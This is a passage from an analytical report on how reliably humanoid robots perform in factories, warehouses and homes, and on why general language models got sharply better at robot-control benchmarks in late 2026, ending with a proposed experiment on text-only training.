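which is nearly twice the target. The robot may have been slow, or it may have spent much of the time waiting for the production line. The totals can't separate the two. If only one robot worked at a time, the hours fill 125 ten-hour shifts, or about six months of weekdays, out of a deployment that Figure puts at 11 months and BMW at ten.

The hours are more informative about the hardware. The forearm failed more often than any other part. It had to fit three joints into a tight space without overheating, and a circuit board inside it passed signals from the main computer to the wrist motors. Figure left that board and the moving cables out of its next robot, Figure 03.

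A short study would probably miss a fault of this kind. If a fault occurs on average once in 500 hours, the chance of seeing it at least once in t hours is 1 − e^(−t/500), which is 6% for 30 hours and 92% for 1,250 hours.

Figure 03 started a harder job at Spartanburg in the summer of 2026. According to 智东西's *Figure03机器人入驻宝马美国工厂，执行真实物流工作* (2026), a Chinese news article, the robot sorts parts into slots and pulls a heavy metal cart. The parts may arrive shifted, rotated or partly hidden, so the robot has to correct its movements as it goes. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) reports that Ulrich Wieland, a BMW logistics executive, said in August that the robots were "still slower than humans". He didn't say by how much.

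### Totes in a warehouse

Digit, a two-legged robot from the American company Agility Robotics, has been in commercial use for nearly three years. At a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, it lifts plastic bins called totes from wheeled robots and puts them on a conveyor. The logistics company GXO, which runs the warehouse, says Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026).

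Agility counts more than 65,000 operating hours across nine customer sites, according to *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026). The company also stated in a filing with the US securities regulator that Digit had moved about 25,000 totes at plants of the parts maker Schaeffler. Together the two tote counts come to about two totes per reported hour. Digit may work faster than that, because the hours include other sites and perhaps time spent waiting or testing. Nobody outside the companies can calculate its speed without the hours and tote count for the same site.

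Accuracy is just as hard to determine. Sellers reports Agility's figure of roughly 98% for Schaeffler, where it would mean about 500 mishandled totes. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an article on an investment site, reports it for GXO and adds that it applies only "while on-task", so a robot that stops for an hour could still have a perfect score. The number of robots is also in doubt, since Schaeffler has said that three Digits work in its US plants and Agility's slides show eight.

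GXO has ordered Digits for two more warehouses from early 2027. The order is better evidence than a press release would be that GXO finds the robot promising. But its chief executive has said that the company has not yet made a return on its humanoids and expects one in a couple of years.

### Remote helpers

Two partners of Physical Intelligence come closer to publishing an intervention rate. Weave's robots fold laundry in a San Francisco laundromat, and Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses. Both use π0.6, a VLA released between π0.5 and π0.7, further trained for the job. When a robot gets stuck, a person takes over remotely.

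Ultra says its robot worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy (Physical Intelligence, 2026). RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that Weave's robot worked without help 92% of the time and that Ultra's handled 165 items an hour. Ultra and Weave, both partners of Physical Intelligence, sell these robots, and Ultra doesn't say whether the shift was typical.

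If a robot needs human help for a share s of the time, one helper can look after at most 1/s robots. That is 12 robots at 92% autonomy and 27 at 96.4%, if the second figure is also a share of time. The real number is smaller, because two robots can get stuck at once and the helper needs time to see what went wrong. How the help is spread out also matters. At 92%, a robot needs 4.8 minutes of help an hour, which could be one long rescue or about 30 ten-second corrections.

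At high speed, even a good success rate means frequent failures. The robot handles 165 items an hour, so if it failed on one in 50, it would need help about 26 times in an eight-hour shift. A 98% success rate would be outstanding in most of the laboratory trials, but a warehouse would have to pay someone to stay on call.

Weave also reports a controlled comparison in which interventions per load of laundry fell by 50%, and runs of repeated missed grasps by 42%, when Physical Intelligence added Weave's own recordings to the model's earlier training. Because the job was the same, this is stronger evidence than the totals from BMW or GXO. It suggests that recordings from the actual job still help a model already trained on a great deal of robot data.

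### One shift without an error

The highest reliability comes from a short trial of a very narrow task. According to Nexithon Technologies, a robot called G2 from the Chinese company PIABOT completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, and cut the time to handle a seat-belt component from 18 seconds to 12.9. The count fits the time, since 2,283 tasks in eight hours is one every 12.6 seconds. By the calculation used earlier for a robot with no failures, the true success rate is at least

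0.05^(1/2283) ≈ 99.87%

with 95% confidence. This holds only for that component, at that workstation, under that day's conditions. It is also unclear whether the 18 seconds was a person's time or another machine's.

Less evidence is available from shops. According to the headline of an advertisement beside Crowe's article, six robots from another Chinese company, AGIBOT, completed 1,730 tasks in a 24-hour trial in a Shanghai convenience store, or about one task per robot every five minutes. That pace may reflect how often customers came in as much as how fast the robots worked.

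### Homes

Homes have no fixtures to hold parts in place, and each is laid out differently. Figure tested its robots in 30 homes that were not in their training data, on tasks that included tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots completed 56% of trials. A trial counted as completed only if the robot finished the whole task. At that rate, and if the attempts are independent, a robot given three chores a day would finish all three about one day in six.

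An otherwise identical model without pretraining on Figure's dataset of human behaviour completed 9%. Both models had learned the chores elsewhere from the same task-specific data, so the gain came from the human behaviour data. This is encouraging for training on data that doesn't come from robots, though the dataset wasn't ordinary text.

The company 1X offers its home robot NEO for $20,000 or $499 a month. It says NEO will arrive with basic autonomy and owners can book a remote expert for unfamiliar or complicated chores. Press accounts emphasize the operators more. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, writes that operators will steer the robot at first, which raises doubts about privacy. Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) describes an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset.

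A chore done by remote control is still useful to the buyer, but it provides no evidence about a learned policy unless the company reports how much of the work the operator did. The operator's corrections can also serve as demonstrations for training, and Ultra uses its remote team's interventions this way.

Videos are a poor substitute for such reports. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten of the robot makers' videos in October 2026. Only three, all from Figure, came with a statement that the robot was acting on its own. Five had no label, and none indicated when a person was steering the robot.

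### What months of work leave untested

Field reports on humanoids rarely compare them with people or simpler machines doing the same job. Without measuring output, stoppages and the cost of supervision in each case, a factory can't tell what a humanoid adds. Ben Armstrong, who directs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, told the New York Times that humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". Factories already use five million industrial robots, so a cheaper machine is often available for a repetitive job.

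Long hours of work also don't show that a robot can generalize. Sellers notes that each of the humanoid deployments covers one task in one controlled area. BMW added safety barriers and partitions at Spartanburg, and Agility's robots have worked in cells that keep people out. A robot that has loaded 90,000 parts in such a place has shown endurance, but it has encountered far less variety than a robot in 30 homes. BMW's pilot in Leipzig may be more informative because the company plans to use AEON, a wheeled humanoid from Hexagon Robotics, both to assemble batteries and to make components.

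Published accounts are also selective, because a company chooses which site, shift and months to describe, and a customer that ended a trial has little reason to announce it.

### Which model moves the robot

| Robot | Task | Language model's part |
|---|---|---|
| Figure 02 at BMW | Load three sheet-metal parts | Figure mentions none |
| Figure 03 at BMW | Sort parts, pull a cart | Movement, as part of the VLA Helix 02 |
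| Digit at GXO | Move totes to a conveyor | Agility mentions none; it combines conventional control with policies trained on demonstrations and in simulation |
| Weave's robot | Fold laundry | Movement, as part of the VLA π0.6 |
| Ultra's robot | Pack orders | Follows an instruction for each subtask and generates the movement, as part of π0.6 |
| Figure's robots in 30 homes | Tidy, fold towels, make beds | Probably movement, as in Helix 02 |
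| NEO | Household chores | Unclear |

Robot.com's R-noid, a wheeled humanoid that packs orders and loads boxes, also runs on Physical Intelligence's software, according to *Delivery robot startup Robot.com bets its next act on wheeled humanoids* (Popa, 2026). None of these companies describes using a text-only model in its robots.

There is also no documented case among these deployments of a general-purpose language model, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude, controlling a robot directly. Companies publish little about their control software, so an unreported case may exist, but the models' slowness and cost make one unlikely on a production line. In Leet and colleagues' trials, the fastest configuration of Astra took 1.1 minutes and cost $4.51 per completed step. If loading one part counts as a step, loading the three parts at BMW would take 3.3 minutes, more than five times the 37 seconds that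 Figure aimed for. Model fees for 30,000 of these three-part loads would be about $406,000, whereas Agility plans to rent out its next Digit for $102,000 a year, including software and maintenance.

These obstacles are much smaller when the model does its work before the robot's shift begins. Claude wrote and debugged software for Anthropic's robot dog, and engineers may already use general-purpose models in the same way for the software around such robots. This use would not be apparent from the companies' figures on hours and totes.

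## What the rapid gains of 2026 show about training

General-purpose models are still too slow and expensive for a job like loading sheet metal, but their scores on robot tests rose quickly in the second half of 2026. Whether those gains are evidence for text-only training depends on what caused them. Better reasoning, for example, could come from more training on text, but gains from training on robot recordings would not show that text is enough.

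### How fast the scores are rising

Leet and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the average scores from their physical trials against the models' release dates, using only the configurations that set a new record when they came out. The fitted scores doubled every 53.9 days between July and October 2026.

The uncertainty estimate used 20,000 resamplings of the scores, with the record-setters picked again and the line refitted each time. The middle 95% of the doubling times ran from 36.1 to 59.5 days. Much of the spread depends on whether Gemini 4 Argon, barely ahead of Claude Opus 5.5, still set a record. In samples where it did, the line was flatter and the doubling times clustered around 53 days, compared with around 42 in the others. Leaving out one record-setter at a time gave doubling times between 44.3 and 61.1 days.

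The interval accounts for chance variation in the trials but not for the choice of six tasks or a four-month window. The newer models also had more chances to set a record, because the team ran GPT-6 Astra in four configurations and Claude Opus 5.5 in three, but ran the older GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 in only one each. The trend can't last, because the best score is already 48.4% and can double only once more without exceeding 100%.

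Playground avoids this ceiling in its Robot Intelligence Index by rating robot policies on a scale like the one for chess players. A lead of D points gives a policy odds of

10^(D/400)

of outscoring its rival on the same benchmark. The VLA π0, the best policy in the index in October 2024, has about 1,250 points, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, has 2,051. The gap of 801 points makes the odds about 100 to 1. The odds double with every 120 points, which took the leading policy about five months on average over the two years, but has taken only about five weeks since September.

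Outscoring π0 is a modest achievement if π0 does badly. A policy that completes 6% of every benchmark outscores one that completes 2%, but neither is useful. The five-week figure also comes from fitting a smooth curve to what looks more like a step. The leader's odds stayed near 20 to 1 from early September until November, when two releases eight days apart, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, raised the top rating by 281 points and the odds fivefold. Models built specifically for robots have stayed on the slower trend.

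Playground's figures for completed tasks are easier to interpret. On five benchmarks, it counts the tasks at which the best policy succeeds in at least 80% of attempts. These made up 17% of tasks in August 2025, 25% a year later and 43% by November 2026. But on the hardest physical tasks of one benchmark, the best language model finishes only one in ten, at about 30 minutes and $115 per completed task. Playground calculates that if the pace since September lasts another year, a model would finish nine in ten, at about 3 minutes and $12 each. The savings come entirely from fewer failures. At one success in ten, $115 per success is $11.50 per attempt, so the cost per success would be little more than that if nearly every attempt succeeded. At the slower two-year pace, a model would finish about a quarter of the tasks.

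A repeated test on physical robots also shows a large gain. XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, gives each model 30 attempts at each of 16 two-armed tasks. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that success rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. The success rate for picking up bread with tongs rose from 10% to 90%, and the newer model unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

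The two models came out 75 days apart, so the success rate doubled in about 70 days. The odds of success rose from 0.24 to 0.70 over the same period, doubling in about 49 days. The doubling time therefore depends on whether success is measured as a rate or as odds, and Leet and colleagues' figure can't be compared directly with Playground's.

### What could have caused the gains

Four kinds of training could explain the gains, and they differ in how much of the benefit a text-only model could share.

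| Possible cause | Could a text-only model have the same training? |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and coding | Yes, since proofs and programs are text |
| Images and 3D objects | Partly, since code can describe a 3D shape but not replace photographs |
| Practice at using computers | Mostly not, since the model learns from pictures of the screen |
| Recordings of robots | No |

To test how far coding ability explains robot skill, Playground compared how 21 language models rank on coding benchmarks and on robot control. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean the same order. Playground then drew a trend line through the 13 models released before October. GPT-6.2 Astra rates 382 points above what its coding scores predict, which multiplies its odds of outscoring π0 by nine. Claude Fable 5.2 is 190 points above the line, which triples its odds. Accounting for general ability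 as well as coding narrows the gaps only slightly, to 362 and 186 points.

Playground infers that laboratories are now tuning their models specifically for robots. It also concedes that public results can't yet identify the cause.

Playground measures coding by percentile, which is a rank and can't show how far ahead the best model is, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Gemini 4 Carbon is at the 84th percentile for coding, close to GPT-6.2 Astra's 86th, and lies near the trend line. Carbon gained 20 percentiles in coding over its predecessor, Argon, but only 70 points in robot control. GPT-6.2 Astra gained 7 percentiles in coding over GPT-6 Astra and 317 points in robot control.

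A skill other than coding or robot control could also put a model above the line. Computer use is a good candidate, because a model must turn a picture into exact coordinates to click a button. In Jia and colleagues' trials, Astra's geometry likewise depended on choosing the right pixel in each camera image.

OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives some support to this explanation. It compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the weaker models in Leet and colleagues' trials.

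| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index) | 60.9 | 61.2 |
| Coding (Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index) | 65.1 | 67.0 |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| Finding a target on a screenshot (ScreenSpot-Pro) | 76.9% | 92.7% |
| Computer-aided design (BenchCAD) | 83.3% | 95.9% |

Scores on the two broad indexes hardly changed, while scores on pointing, 3D design and robot control rose a lot. But so did scores on command-line work, which is mostly text. The table compares only two models, which is too few to separate the possible causes of these gains.

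People in the industry disagree about how Astra gained its spatial ability. 徐 (2026), in *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天*, reports one view that OpenAI hired many people to build 3D models and label the paths of moving objects. Li Tianyu, of the Chinese company 源策未来, thinks instead that the model learned by trial and error in virtual worlds that it entered by writing code. His explanation is more favourable to text-only training, because a program can return its results as numbers. Neither side has shown evidence from inside OpenAI.

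### What the companies have disclosed

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, describes the training data only as "diverse datasets" that OpenAI filtered. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) cites a summary of Astra's training content that OpenAI published under the EU's AI Act. Even if such a summary names robot recordings, it can't show how much they improved the model's control of robots.

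OpenAI had robot data. Gizchina's *OpenAI is Training Robots in Secret* describes about 100 workers who taught robot arms by moving small plastic copies of them, but it doesn't establish that the recordings went into GPT-6 Astra. 胡 (2026), in *Astra上线近90天后，机器人“大脑”企业心态变了*, cites several unnamed industry insiders who say that OpenAI spent heavily on data before Astra's launch, some of it from robots. They also don't say which model the data was for.

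OpenAI's account suggests that Astra's skill at controlling robots came as a surprise. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, reports that at the start of the year OpenAI's researchers expected to build their robot models on work such as Sora, its video generator. A spokesperson said that the general models had since proved directly applicable to robots, so OpenAI moved its robotics researchers into its main research team. OpenAI would have had less reason to be surprised if it had deliberately trained Astra to control robots. But it was also under pressure to cut costs, and the spokesperson didn't say what Astra was trained on.

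OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doesn't mention robots either. Its headings cover professional work, computer use, code and cybersecurity. The omission is weak evidence against deliberate tuning, since companies usually advertise what they have worked on. After XDOF published its results, though, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, praised the new model's robotics skills.

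The test results give only indirect clues about how Google and Anthropic trained their models. Google DeepMind has trained robot models for years, yet Gemini 4 Carbon controls robots about as well as its coding scores predict. Owning robot data evidently doesn't guarantee that a company's general model will benefit from it. Fable 5.2 controls robots better than its coding scores predict, which could reflect robot training at Anthropic, but also better vision or more practice at using computers.

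In Leet and colleagues' trials, each of the three companies had one model in the weaker group and a newer one in the stronger group. The companies may have added similar training at about the same time, or general progress may have brought their newer models past the same threshold.

### What roboticists expect

Roboticists disagree about whether general models will still need large amounts of physical data. Guanya Shi of Carnegie Mellon University told Shao that OpenAI seems to regard robotics as "no longer a special problem". Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that one large model could plausibly supply both the reasoning and the movements. Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, has said his biggest mistake was not believing in AI enough, according to 徐. He pointed out that a GPT model could make a robot change paints and clean its brush without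 any training by Unitree, though this example does not show what training OpenAI had already given the model.

Wang Hao, co-founder of the robot-model company 自变量, expects a long struggle. He told 胡 that robots need data on force, touch and rotation that pictures and language can't describe, and that simply collecting more data won't help while most recordings lack feedback on what the action achieved. According to O'Shei (2026), *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*, Russ Tedrake of MIT says that companies on factory floors gather site-specific data that general datasets can't reproduce. Weave's laundry robots are a small example, as they needed half as much help after training on the company's own recordings.

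These predictions match the speakers' business interests. Companies that make robot bodies gain if anyone can rent a model to control them, but companies that make the control models do not. The evidence on touch does support the skeptics, since Astra has been least reliable at contact. But that evidence covers only what Astra can do now, and the success with tongs shows how quickly one such weakness can shrink.

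### An experiment that would isolate text-only training

The pretraining comparisons described earlier changed the starting model of a robot policy, but all the policies then learned from robot demonstrations. To find out what text alone provides, a laboratory would need to train four versions of one strong model:

| | No robot recordings | Robot recordings |
|---|---|---|
| **No images or video** | Text only | Text, plus joint angles, forces and commands as numbers |
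| **Images and video** | Text and pictures | Everything |

The four models would share the same design, the same body of text and the same later training in reasoning and coding. Versions without pictures or recordings would get extra text to keep the total amount of training equal. The text should exclude robot logs and descriptions written by models trained on images, because those descriptions could pass on information from the images.

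All four models would then control the same robots through one harness. Berman and colleagues found that the connection to the robot can matter as much as the model. *JustRUA* (2026), a controlled study of GPT-6 robot agents, found that ready-made skills and the ability to write code were not equally useful to GPT-6 Astra. In the main test, every model would receive the same positions, shapes and forces as text, measured by the same software. A further test would give camera images to the two models that can use them. Comparing the tests would separate the effect of training on images from the effect of having a camera during the task.

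The tasks should be new, so that no description of them is in the training text, and should range from moving a block to inserting a plug. Fast tasks should allow the models to write a program in advance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of about 50% and 60%, each model needs roughly

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.10² ≈ 390 trials

where 0.84 is the allowance for the 80% chance and 0.25 is the variance of a trial that succeeds half the time. Four models would need about 1,570 trials, fewer than the 1,800 that Leet and colleagues ran.

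If the text-only model performed as well as the one trained on pictures, the pictures would mainly be a substitute for measuring instruments. If it did as well on coarse movements but fell behind on insertion, and the version with typed forces did not fall behind, that would support Brooks's view that what is missing is a record of touch. If the text-only model failed even at moving blocks, that would be strong evidence for Moravec's and LeCun's position.

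Training the four models would be the expensive part of this test. Smaller models would cost less to train, but they might fail regardless of their training data, as the small GPT-6 Luna did on every LIBERO-10 attempt. Four failures would provide no evidence about the effect of text-only training. A cheaper approximation would compare DeepSeek's text-only v4 Flash with its later Flash models that accept images. These models come from one developer but probably differ in more than their use of images, so a performance gap between them would be suggestive at best.
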